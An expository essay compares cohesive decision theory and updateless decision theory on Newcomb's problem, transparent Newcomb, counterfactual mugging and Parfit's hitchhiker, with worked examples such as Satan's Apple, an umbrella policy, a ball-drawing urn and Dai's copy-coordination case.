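# Cohesive and Updateless Decision Theory Compared on Newcomb's Problem and Three Related Cases

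## Four prediction cases and the ideas needed to compare the theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know what will result from her acts. The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), and Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the web forum LessWrong in 2009. Under both theories, an agent should do what the best overall policy prescribes for her situation, and she should rank policies from a standpoint that leaves out what she has since learned.

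An agent ordinarily does better by using everything she knows, so a proposal of this kind needs a justification. The justification comes from thought experiments in which somebody predicts the agent's choice and treats her well or badly according to the prediction. Four of them have become standard tests: Newcomb's problem, a variant of it with transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker. Agents who follow the orthodox theories tend to do badly in some of these cases, ending up poor or dying in a desert, though philosophers disagree about whether that counts against the theories.

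### Credence, utility and policy

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values a possibility. In the four cases below, utility equals dollars, so a second thousand is worth as much to her as the first.

To get the expected utility of an act, the agent takes each way the world might be, multiplies its utility by her credence in it on the supposition that she performs the act, and adds up the products. In Meacham's notation, with *w* for a possible world and *a* for an act:

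EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) × u(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*

Meacham uses cr(*w* : *a*) as a placeholder for the credence in *w* on the supposition of *a*. There is more than one way to suppose something, and the two orthodox theories differ only in how they fill the placeholder. Under both, the agent should perform an act with the highest expected utility.

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. For example, "Carry an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it at home" is part of a policy. If the agent can only face one situation, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The two choices differ when she may learn something before she acts, because a policy also assigns acts to situations in which she would have learned something else.

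Orthodox theories rank acts by the agent's current credences, which already reflect all her evidence. We call such a theory an updating theory.

### Two ways of supposing an act

Suppose a sensible person can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use this choice to separate two questions. The first is what we should infer if we learn that she took the $1. We should suspect she had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. The second is what would have happened if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100. She would have been $99 poorer.

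Evidential decision theory treats the act as something the agent learns, so it fills the placeholder with conditional probability. The agent rules out every world in which she does not perform the act and scales up her credences in the rest until they sum to 1. An act scores well if learning that she had performed it would be good news.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, so an act scores well if it would bring about good things. One way to make this precise is imaging. The agent takes each world where she does not perform the act and moves its probability to the nearest world where she does, instead of throwing the original world out. The nearest world is one that keeps fixed whatever the act cannot change.

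An example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows the difference in numbers. Tobacco companies once suggested that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Imagine an agent who believes this. She enjoys smoking a little (worth 1 to her) and dreads cancer a good deal more (a loss of 10). Her credence in cancer is 0.8 conditional on smoking and 0.2 conditional on abstaining. Add to the textbook's figures an even chance that she will smoke, and the four possibilities look like this:

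| World | Utility | Credence | Conditional on smoking | Imaged on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes, cancer | −9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Smokes, no cancer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Abstains, cancer | −10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains, no cancer | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning on smoking raises her credence in cancer from 0.5 to 0.8, since smoking is a sign of the gene. Imaging on smoking leaves it at 0.5. The 0.1 in "abstains, cancer" moves to "smokes, cancer", because a woman with the gene would still have had the gene if she had smoked, and the 0.4 in "abstains, no cancer" moves to "smokes, no cancer" for the same reason.

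The evidential expected utility of smoking is then −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7, against −2 for abstaining, so she should abstain. The causal figures, which follow from the definition of imaging and the added even chance, are −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, so she should smoke. The causal figures differ by the 1 unit of pleasure, and would do so whatever her credence in the gene. Many people find the causal verdict the sane one. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, but opinion on it is much more divided.

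### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) traces the essay's influence. Box A contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if she predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if she predicted two-boxing. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and required only that the agent have enormous confidence in her. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she is right 99% of the time.

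An evidential agent takes one box. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever that accuracy is above 50.05%.

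A causal agent takes both boxes, because the predictor has already acted and nothing she does now will change what is in box B. Let *p* be her credence that box B is full. Imaging on either act leaves *p* unchanged, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000. Schwarz's textbook supports this with an imaginary friend who has looked inside box B and will signal which choice would be better for the agent. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore already knows what a better-informed friend would advise, and it would be strange to do the opposite.

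One-boxers reply by pointing at the bank balances. Most of them have a million and most two-boxers have a thousand. Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich*, answers for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million: by the time they chose, it was not there to take, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". An evidential agent won't be moved by that, because she denies that one-boxing is irrational in the first place. (Some refined versions of evidential theory do recommend two-boxing, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, but "evidential decision theory" here means the plain version given above.)

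Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper is a classic statement of causal decision theory, tried to show that evidential agents have the same trouble with money. In their case, as Meacham reports it, both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what is in them before she chooses. One difficulty is that some agents would make correct prediction impossible. An agent who would leave the $1,000 behind only if she saw that box B was empty will prove any prediction wrong, so Meacham has to exclude such agents from the case.

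Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit their version to Gary Drescher, avoid the difficulty by having the predictor consider only what the agent would do if she saw both boxes full. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would then leave the $1,000. This report uses this version, with the same payoffs and 99% accuracy as before. The agent might see box B full or empty and has two possible acts in each case, so there are four possible policies.

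Here both updating theories recommend taking both boxes. The causal reasoning is the same as before, but the evidential reasoning changes because the agent can now see what is in box B. If she sees the million, her credence that the box is full is already 1, and conditioning on either choice doesn't change it. She therefore compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both. If she sees an empty box, she compares $1,000 with nothing and again takes both. The predictor foresees this in 99 cases out of 100, so agents who follow either theory nearly always see an empty box and receive $1,000.

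Some people who one-box in the opaque case do not reason evidentially. Schwarz writes on his blog that many one-boxers in one of his undergraduate classes agreed, after some discussion, that their reasons also applied to transparent boxes. Their argument concerned the value of committing to one-boxing, which is not part of evidential decision theory.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which, unlike in the Newcomb cases, the agent cannot gain from a prediction in the situation where she makes her choice. Omega, a perfectly honest being and flawless predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega tells the agent all this, adds that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the money.

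Nesov rules out the easy justifications for paying. The deal is unique, so the agent cannot pay now to look like a payer next time. She had never heard of the game before the toss, so she had no chance to commit herself. He also stipulates that she should not console herself with other branches of a quantum universe in which the coin fell the other way.

The case had at least one forerunner, a puzzle by Josh Korff quoted in a comment under *Counterfactual mugging* on LessWrong. In it, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. Nesov's version has the advantage of a single toss and a single request.

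Both updating theories recommend refusing to pay (LessWrong Wiki, *Counterfactual mugging*). The causal agent refuses because paying cannot change how the coin landed. The evidential agent knows that it landed tails, so she already gives credence 0 to every world in which she receives $10,000. By the definition of conditional probability, no act of hers can then be evidence that she is in one of those worlds. On either theory, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

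This makes the case harder than the transparent boxes. There, a person who leaves $1,000 in box A at least has the million and can reflect that people like her tend to get it. If she pays Omega $100, she never gets anything in return, because she would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Of the four cases, the last is the closest to ordinary life, and only the two Newcomb problems are older. Parfit (1984) imagines that his car has broken down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a great reward if she will take him home, where he keeps his money. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because paying will then be worse for him. The driver can see from his face that he is lying, so he spends the night in the desert.

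Parfit thinks the man cannot decide, there and then, to keep the promise. Someone who knows that he will not pay when the time comes cannot decide to pay, any more than he can decide to do anything else he knows he will not do. To make the promise sincerely, he would have to be a different sort of person, one disposed to keep promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

The dying traveller, the driver who reads faces and the trip to a cash machine come from Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*. Parfit's own version mentions no sums of money, and nobody dies in it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's later version, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The driver wants $1,000 on reaching town and detects lies with 99% accuracy, but she cannot enforce payment.

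The agent chooses in town, after the rescue. A causal agent does not pay, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent does not pay either. She already knows that she is safe, so paying gives her no new evidence about whether the driver stopped for her, only the bad news that she is $1,000 poorer. If either agent can foresee this in the desert, she cannot honestly say that she will pay, and in 99 cases out of 100 the driver leaves her there.

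Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem. In each, a predictor confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if she predicts that the agent, after seeing that they have the benefit, will give up $1,000. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver here but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, since a death in the desert is vivid and failing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. If they are right, intuitions about any one of these cases are weak evidence for a theory.

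### The view from beforehand

An agent can bind herself if she can commit irrevocably to a later course of action. Suppose she gains this ability before the predictor examines her, and she knows that she will face the transparent boxes. Meacham's evidential agent binds herself to take one box whatever she sees, because she expects committed one-boxers to find the million and two-boxers to find box B empty. A causal agent given enough notice will do the same, because her commitment will cause the predictor to fill the box.

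However, a causal agent sees a reason to bind herself to one box only if she can do so before the prediction is made. Meacham describes a Newcomb predictor who made her prediction before the agent was born. No commitment by the agent can influence that prediction, so a causal agent sees nothing to gain from binding herself and takes both boxes. An evidential agent would still want to bind herself to one box, because her commitment is good evidence of what the predictor predicted.

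Before Omega's toss, paying also has the higher expected value. Nesov puts the expected gain from being a payer at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with nothing for a refuser. Someone who knew about the game in advance would do well to sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she ever refused to pay Omega the $100. In the desert case, Parfit says that it would have been better for him to be trustworthy. Both kinds of agent would willingly bind themselves to pay the driver.

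An evidential agent may even pay to stay ignorant. In an exercise in Schwarz's textbook, a 95% accurate predictor threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays £100,000. She should pay, because if she sees the contents she will take both boxes whatever they are, and can expect £51,000. If she pays, she will take only the opaque box and can expect £950,000 minus the fee, or £850,000.

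The agent's desires stay the same in each of these cases. She learns something true (that box B is full, that the coin landed tails, or that she is safe in town), and because of this she does what she would earlier have paid to prevent.

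## Cohesive decision theory and the case for it

If an agent would pay to bind herself, she expects to do something later that she disapproves of now. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) attribute this to her inability to bind herself rather than to a flaw in her decision theory. Meacham's paper is a reply to them. Most of it examines whether this defense works, and cohesive decision theory appears near the end as a counterexample. The theory takes up about two pages, much of which is a single long footnote.

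### Satan's Apple

In the main example, which has no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that after two minutes he has offered her all of them. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. She loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her, if and only if she takes infinitely many pieces.

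Suppose Eve thinks that whether she takes one piece has no bearing on whether she takes the others. When Satan offers her the first piece, she reasons that if she is going to take infinitely many of the rest, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have the extra half apple. If she is going to take only finitely many of the rest, taking the first piece can't make her lose the Garden, and she again gains half an apple. So she takes it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after 100. Evidential and causal agents both go wrong here, even though they can foresee the outcome.

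Arntzenius and colleagues agree that if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, she should take some large finite number rather than all of them. No finite number is best, since one more piece is always an improvement, but taking them all is plainly worse than taking none. Her trouble comes from having to choose one piece at a time. Planning to take a million pieces and then stop doesn't help, because when the next piece arrives she is free to reconsider, and taking it has the higher expected utility. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires Eve to get herself expelled.

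To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers, who sit in separate cubicles and decide about one piece each. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve and knows that he cannot influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Every adviser reasons well, but Eve is still ruined. An evidential theorist might say that adviser 37 should advise against it because the others probably think as he does, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject that reasoning. They conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

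### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalizes this remark into the Binding Principle, and the remark's authors confirmed to him that they hold it. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Binding here means having the extra option, at any point, of choosing an act that takes the agent straight to wherever a given course of action would have led. Willpower is different from binding, and Meacham points out that it would not help an orthodox agent. If she always carries out her plans but only plans what her theory approves at each step, she will end up where she would have without any plans.

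The principle has consequences that its proponents may not welcome. In a later paper, Arntzenius described a series of ten baseball games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A causal agent ignores this and bets on the Yankees, with an expected gain of $7 over the series. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox every time, because that bet wins more if she has been told she will win and loses less if she has been told she will lose. She can expect to lose $7 over the series.

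The Binding Principle weakens this seemingly good answer to evidential theorists who cite their winnings in Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent who could bind herself would commit to the Yankees before the predictor spoke, so under the principle her losses don't count against her theory. The principle doesn't excuse the causal agent's losses in Newcomb's problem if the predictor acted before she was born. So a principle that causal theorists put forward to defend orthodoxy strengthens an argument for their rivals.

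It does protect causal theory in other cases. In Death in Damascus, a man knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city by reliably predicting where he would go. Whenever he leans towards one city, he has reason to prefer the other. Meacham discusses a longer version, due to Reed Richter, in which the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, and decides step by step. In five hours, jackals will come for anyone still in the desert. A causal agent sets out for one city, grows more confident that Death is there, and turns round. He repeats this until he has only just enough time to reach the nearer city. He could have foreseen that he would waste four hours, and if he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk there.

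Meacham rejects the principle anyway. He compares it with an older defence of causal theory, which holds that Death in Damascus is harmless to the theory because the man could toss a coin to choose his city. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man's chance of surviving rises from almost zero to one half, so he faces a different and much easier problem. An agent who can bind herself also faces a different problem, because she has more acts to choose from, and a theory's good advice in that problem does not excuse its bad advice in the original. Meacham adds that omniscience would be useful too, but we still judge a theory by its advice to people who lack it.

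Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, also objects to the talk of punishment. The case is designed so that each act leading to Eve's ruin is the most effective one available to her. Greene thinks someone who cares only about the effects of acts should grant that rational agents fare badly in such cases.

Meacham does accept a weaker excuse. If no rule could spare agents who cannot bind themselves, it would be unfair to blame a particular rule for failing to. To show that this excuse does not apply, he needs a rule that does spare them, and he offers cohesive decision theory as an example.

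### Ranking strategies instead of acts

The idea is to have the agent do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, whether or not she ever had the chance. Meacham defines a decision problem as the agent's current credences, her current utilities and the acts available to her, taken together. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it. It is therefore a kind of policy, in which the agent's state of mind and her options make up the situation. The value of a strategy *CS* is its cohesive expected utility:

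CoEU(*CS*) = Σ ic(*w* : *CS*) × iu(*w*), summed over all worlds *w*

In the formula, *CS* is the proposition that the agent will follow the strategy. The function ic gives her initial credences. Meacham prefers to understand these as her ur-prior (the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence) rather than as the first credences she happened to have. The term ic(*w* : *CS*) is her initial credence in the world *w* on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu(*w*) is the utility she initially assigns to *w*. The agent should find a strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility and perform the act it assigns to her actual decision problem.

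The colon is a placeholder, as in the ordinary formula for expected utility. It stands for conditional probability in evidential cohesive theory and for imaging in causal cohesive theory.

In Satan's Apple the two versions agree, since nothing there depends on a prediction. Taking every piece scores −9, and stopping after 100 pieces scores almost 1. Eve no longer compares acts one at a time while holding the rest of her conduct fixed, so her reasoning about the first piece no longer applies. Cohesive decision theory also handles the baseball bets well. Always betting on the Yankees is worth $7 from the initial standpoint, so a cohesive agent keeps doing it even after the predictor announces that she will lose.

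Meacham sees a further advantage in what Brian Skyrms called self-recommendation. A decision rule recommends itself if, when an agent uses it to rank comprehensive strategies, the strategies that describe someone who follows the rule come out among the best. Evidential theory fails this test with the transparent boxes, where it ranks taking one box whatever she sees above its own advice. Causal theory fails it in Satan's Apple. Cohesive theory does well almost by construction, because it takes its advice from the top-ranked strategy. Meacham adds a caution: he devised the test for rules that use only current credences, current utilities and available acts, and the formula above uses initial ones. (He also gives a second formula that fits the test.)

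### How evidence still matters

Meacham argues in the long footnote that a cohesive agent still takes account of what she has learned. Her evidence does not affect how she ranks strategies, but it changes her current credences, which are part of the decision problem to which her strategy assigns an act. If she learns something new, she faces a different decision problem, and the same strategy may assign a different act to it.

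Take the choice of whether to carry an umbrella, with some invented figures. The forecast is equally likely to be "rain" or "dry". It rains 80% of the time after a forecast of rain and 10% of the time after a dry one. Carrying the umbrella costs 1, and getting wet costs 5. Four policies are possible, and each total below is the sum of what the policy contributes under either forecast:

| Policy | If forecast is rain | If forecast is dry | Total |
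|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Carry only if forecast is rain | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Carry only if forecast is dry | −2 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Never carry | −2 | −0.25 | −2.25 |

The agent ranks these policies before she hears any forecast, and the best one is to follow the forecast. An agent who follows an updating theory would do the same. After a forecast of rain, she compares −1 for carrying with −4 for not carrying, so she carries. After a dry forecast, she compares −1 for carrying with −0.5 for not carrying, so she does not carry.

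The two approaches agree whenever the agent's policy does not affect what she will learn, and what she would do after learning one thing does not affect how she fares after learning another. Meacham does not derive this result, but it follows from the formula. Under these conditions, the cohesive expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each thing she might learn. Each term is the updated expected utility of her act, weighted by how likely she was to learn that thing. To maximise the sum she must maximise each term, as an updating agent does.

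The prediction cases break these conditions. What the agent would do if she saw a full box affects whether she sees one. In counterfactual mugging, what she would do if the coin landed tails determines what she gets if it lands heads. Satan's Apple breaks them in a different way, because how bad it is for Eve to take one piece depends on what she does about all the others.

### Plans that nobody made

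Meacham mentions similar, older proposals by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, in which an agent's earlier standpoint also governs a later act. As he reads them, these proposals depend on the agent having planned or committed herself. Cohesive theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. Like the orthodox theories, it is a rule for choosing acts in decision problems.

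McClennen's view is known as resolute choice. His agent sees that a plan has the highest expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor that she drops at a particular moment: when the time comes to act, what matters is how good the plan looked when she dropped it. The trouble is that someone who first hears of Newcomb's predictor when the boxes are already in front of her has never dropped an anchor. On Greene's reading, resolute choice then agrees with causal theory and she takes both boxes. The same would go for counterfactual mugging, where she hears of the game only after the toss. (McClennen's text may allow other readings. Kollin, in an online discussion, finds that resoluteness is sometimes an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a particular sensitivity to where a choice falls in a sequence.)

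On Gauthier's 1986 proposal, as Greene restates it, an agent should now do her part of a plan if following it would have maximised expected utility at some earlier time, even if she never resolved to follow it. But Gauthier does not say which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should take one box if that time is before the prediction and two if it is after. He later retreated to a narrower view, on which an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. This view allows Parfit's hitchhiker to pay the driver, since he is better off rescued and $1,000 poorer than left in the desert. It does not allow someone to carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone, because she would have done better never to have made it.

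Cohesive decision theory avoids both gaps. The commitment is hypothetical, so it doesn't matter whether anyone warned the agent, and the agent's initial credences provide a fixed basis for judging the commitment.

In Satan's Apple, however, if Eve has actually planned to stop at some point, the planning theories require her to stop there, whereas cohesive theory only permits it, as Meacham acknowledges. No strategy is best, because stopping one piece later is always better. When there is no best option, Meacham permits any that comes within a tiny margin of the upper limit, which here is 1. If stopping after 100 pieces is close enough, so is stopping after 200 or a million. Whichever piece Satan offers, some permitted strategy has Eve take it, so if she never settles on one strategy, she could take every piece without breaking the rule. Meacham's rule does not require her ruin, which is all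 his argument needs, but it does not guarantee that she stays in the Garden.

### The drinker and other costs

Meacham concedes that cohesive theory has counterintuitive results of its own. Under its evidential version, an agent who can see a million dollars in one transparent box should leave the thousand in the other. Many people will find that absurd, even though agents disposed to do it usually end up rich.

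His other example concerns a drinker who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will give in and drink if she goes. Suppose an evening there without drinking is worth 1 to her, an evening there drinking is worth −10, and staying at home is worth 0. If she is 90% sure she would drink, going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.9. Evidential theory therefore implies that she should stay at home, which is sensible. But under cohesive theory she should go to the bar, because the best comprehensive strategy is to go and not drink.

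This happens because the formula values a strategy by supposing that the agent follows it throughout, which leaves out the chance that she will fail to follow it. This makes Meacham's claim that the theory requires no willpower less impressive. The rule does apply to people without willpower, but it gives them advice that only works for people who have it.

He does not claim that these drawbacks are small or that cohesive theory is correct, and he allows that some orthodox theory may still be the most plausible overall. But he argues that the disasters of orthodox agents count against orthodoxy, because a rule exists that would not have required them.

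### Later discussion

Later philosophers have mostly mentioned the theory in passing. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, bring it into the dispute over whether evidential agents merely manage the news, choosing acts because they would be glad to learn of them. They observe that a cohesive agent takes one box because doing so fits a hypothetical earlier plan, so one-boxing need not be managing the news. This is true of the act, but in the evidential version of the theory the agent still ranks the plans by what following them would indicate.

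Isaacs and Levinstein also imagine the agent binding herself at the beginning of her life, before anyone has made a prediction. The formula does not guarantee that order of events, and Greene objects on this basis. He thinks a good theory should recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and should let people smoke if a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In his view, the evidential version gets the smoking case wrong, which leaves the causal version. But a causal agent gains from committing to one box only if the prediction has not yet been made, and an agent stripped of all her evidence does not know the date.

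Let *q* be her initial credence that the prediction has not yet been made, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. Committing to taking one box then gains her about $1,000,000 × *q* and costs her $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.001. Greene doubts that there is any fact about what *q* should be. Even if there is, he thinks the advice should not change with the date of the prediction, since the policy of taking one box pays just as well either way. He suggests that a theory might avoid the problem if it were based on the output of the agent's decision procedure, without reference to time or causation.

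## Updateless decision theory and the case for it

Nine years earlier, Wei Dai had published a theory of the kind Greene suggests. His LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) combines ideas from discussions on the forum with a few of his own. He wrote it partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar theory, timeless decision theory, and seemed unlikely to publish it soon. Dai writes as if for someone designing an artificial agent, so he talks about programs and strings where Meacham talks about worlds and credences.

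### An algorithm choosing its own output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. The algorithm has access to its own source code and receives an input X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data. It must return an output string Y. The question is what S ought to be, so "run S and see what comes out" does not answer it.

To compare two outputs, the agent works out what would follow from each. Some consequences follow directly from the code. If S returns Y on input X, any program that calls S with X will receive Y, which may change the rest of its run. Other consequences follow from logic. A program might call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, so fixing the output of S also fixes that subroutine's output. A subroutine might also match S only partially, by returning just the first bit of S's output or by agreeing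 with S on only some inputs.

Dai then treats the physical universe as another program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program the universe is, so she has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on, and preferences about how each one runs. An execution history is a complete record of one program's run. Her utility function U assigns a number to a whole sequence E of execution histories, one for each program. If she cares about each program separately, her preferences reduce to the more familiar combination of a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run.

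The first version of the theory, UDT1, has the agent do the following when she receives X:

1. For each possible output Y, form a probability distribution P_Y over the sequences of histories, on the supposition that S returns Y for input X.
2. For each Y, multiply the probability of every sequence by its utility and add up the products: Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).
3. Return the Y with the highest sum.

In a case from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever her twin does. Dai does not work through this case in his post, but UDT1 applies directly if the twins run the same algorithm on the same input. The world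 program then calls S twice with the same X, so both calls must return the same output. S returns "cooperate", because that leads to $1,000,000 and "defect" leads to $1,000.

### The missing subroutine

The first step was easy here because we are told that the twins reason alike. In general, an agent can't work out everything that follows from her output, since that would take unlimited computing power. Dai therefore assumes that she has a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which gives her beliefs about the likely consequences. He doesn't explain how it works, and he calls the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem. He also isn't sure that one should maximise expected utility when the uncertainty is mathematical, and describes this part of the theory as a "temporary placeholder".

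In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister states the theory more formally and treats the intuition as a function M, which takes an input, an output and a sequence of histories and returns a probability. His only requirement is that the probabilities sum to 1 for each input and output. He thinks Dai generally assumes that M has access to the source code of the world programs, but he leaves this out of the definition because Dai never explains how M works.

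This makes UDT1 less definite than it looks. Two agents could follow the formula faithfully and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, if one agent's intuition linked the predictor's output to her own and the other's did not. People who say that UDT recommends one-boxing are assuming that the agent's intuition makes this link.

The second open problem Dai names is how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. The physicist Max Tegmark has suggested that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai thinks a general decision theory should assume this by default, since we cannot rule it out. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics, or at least over the parts that depend on her choices.

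### Learning without updating

In UDT1, the agent doesn't revise her probabilities, because she doesn't need to. A program will run the same way whatever she chooses if it never calls S with input X and nothing in it depends logically on what S returns for X. If she values each program separately, such a program adds the same amount to the sum for each choice, so it can't change which sum is highest.

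Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. A program draws all ten without replacement. Before each draw, it calls S with the colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability *p* that the next ball will be red. The agent scores log₂ *p* if the ball is red and log₂ (1 − *p*) if it is white. These scores are never above zero, and a confident wrong prediction scores very low. She wants to maximise her average score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls can be drawn.

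Consider what S should return if the first ball was red. It receives this input only in the orders that begin with a red ball, and in four ninths of those the second ball is also red. Over those orders, the average score for the second prediction is

4/9 × log₂ *p* + 5/9 × log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = 4/9, which is also the probability a Bayesian would reach by updating on the first draw. The updateless agent has not ruled out the orders that begin with a white ball, so they still count towards her average, but what she returns after a red ball doesn't affect them.

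The same reasoning applies after any series of draws. S should always return the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. In Dai's sample run the first two balls are red, and the predictions begin 1/2, 4/9, 3/8. Once the fifth red ball has come out, the prediction drops to 0 and stays there. The run ends with a score of about −7.98. (Any other order would give the same total, because there are 252 possible colour sequences, this method gives each of them a probability of 1/252, and log₂ (1/252) is about −7.98.)

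The umbrella example served the same purpose for cohesive theory, and it worked for the same reason. The agent's prediction after one series of draws does not affect which balls come out or how she scores after a different series. Dai's program for counterfactual mugging lacks this independence, because the branch where Omega may pay contains a prediction of what S returns in the other branch.

Dai also suggests a cruder way to solve the urn problem. The agent could generate a random function from draws to predictions, compute its average score, repeat this many times and keep the best function. This method searches through whole policies, whereas UDT1 as he defined it chooses one output for one input, a difference he realised six months later was important.

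### Two copies who must choose differently

In February 2010, Dai posted a correction. He had often described UDT1 as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then applying it, but his definition only has the agent find the best output for the input she has received. He had assumed that the two procedures would always lead to the same acts, until he found what looked like a counterexample.

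Omega tells the agent that it has just copied her and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Hers is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything.

Under UDT1, copy 1 has to ask what her choice implies about copy 2's. Suppose that if she chooses A, copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, if she chooses B, copy 2 also chooses B, so both options are worth nothing. That can't be right, because the copies can win by choosing differently. Now suppose that if she chooses A, copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, if she chooses B, copy 2 chooses A, so both options seem to be worth $10. She has no reason to prefer either and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they both get nothing.

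We could fix UDT1 by giving it a mathematical intuition that makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each copy would then choose correctly. However, someone would first have to work out the solution and write it into the intuition, which was supposed to help the agent find the solution.

Dai instead changed what the agent chooses. In UDT1.1, she sets her input aside and considers every map from inputs to outputs that she might implement. In this case there are four:

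| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two maps are equally good. The agent picks the first of them by some fixed rule and makes the choice it assigns to her number. The other copy uses the same rule and picks the same map, so the two choose differently and win.

In McAllister's notation, the value of a map *f* is

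EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E), summed over all sequences E

where M(*f*, E) is the probability that the programs run as E describes if the agent implements *f*. The input does not appear in this formula. She can therefore find the best map once, before she knows anything, and afterwards only needs to remember it.

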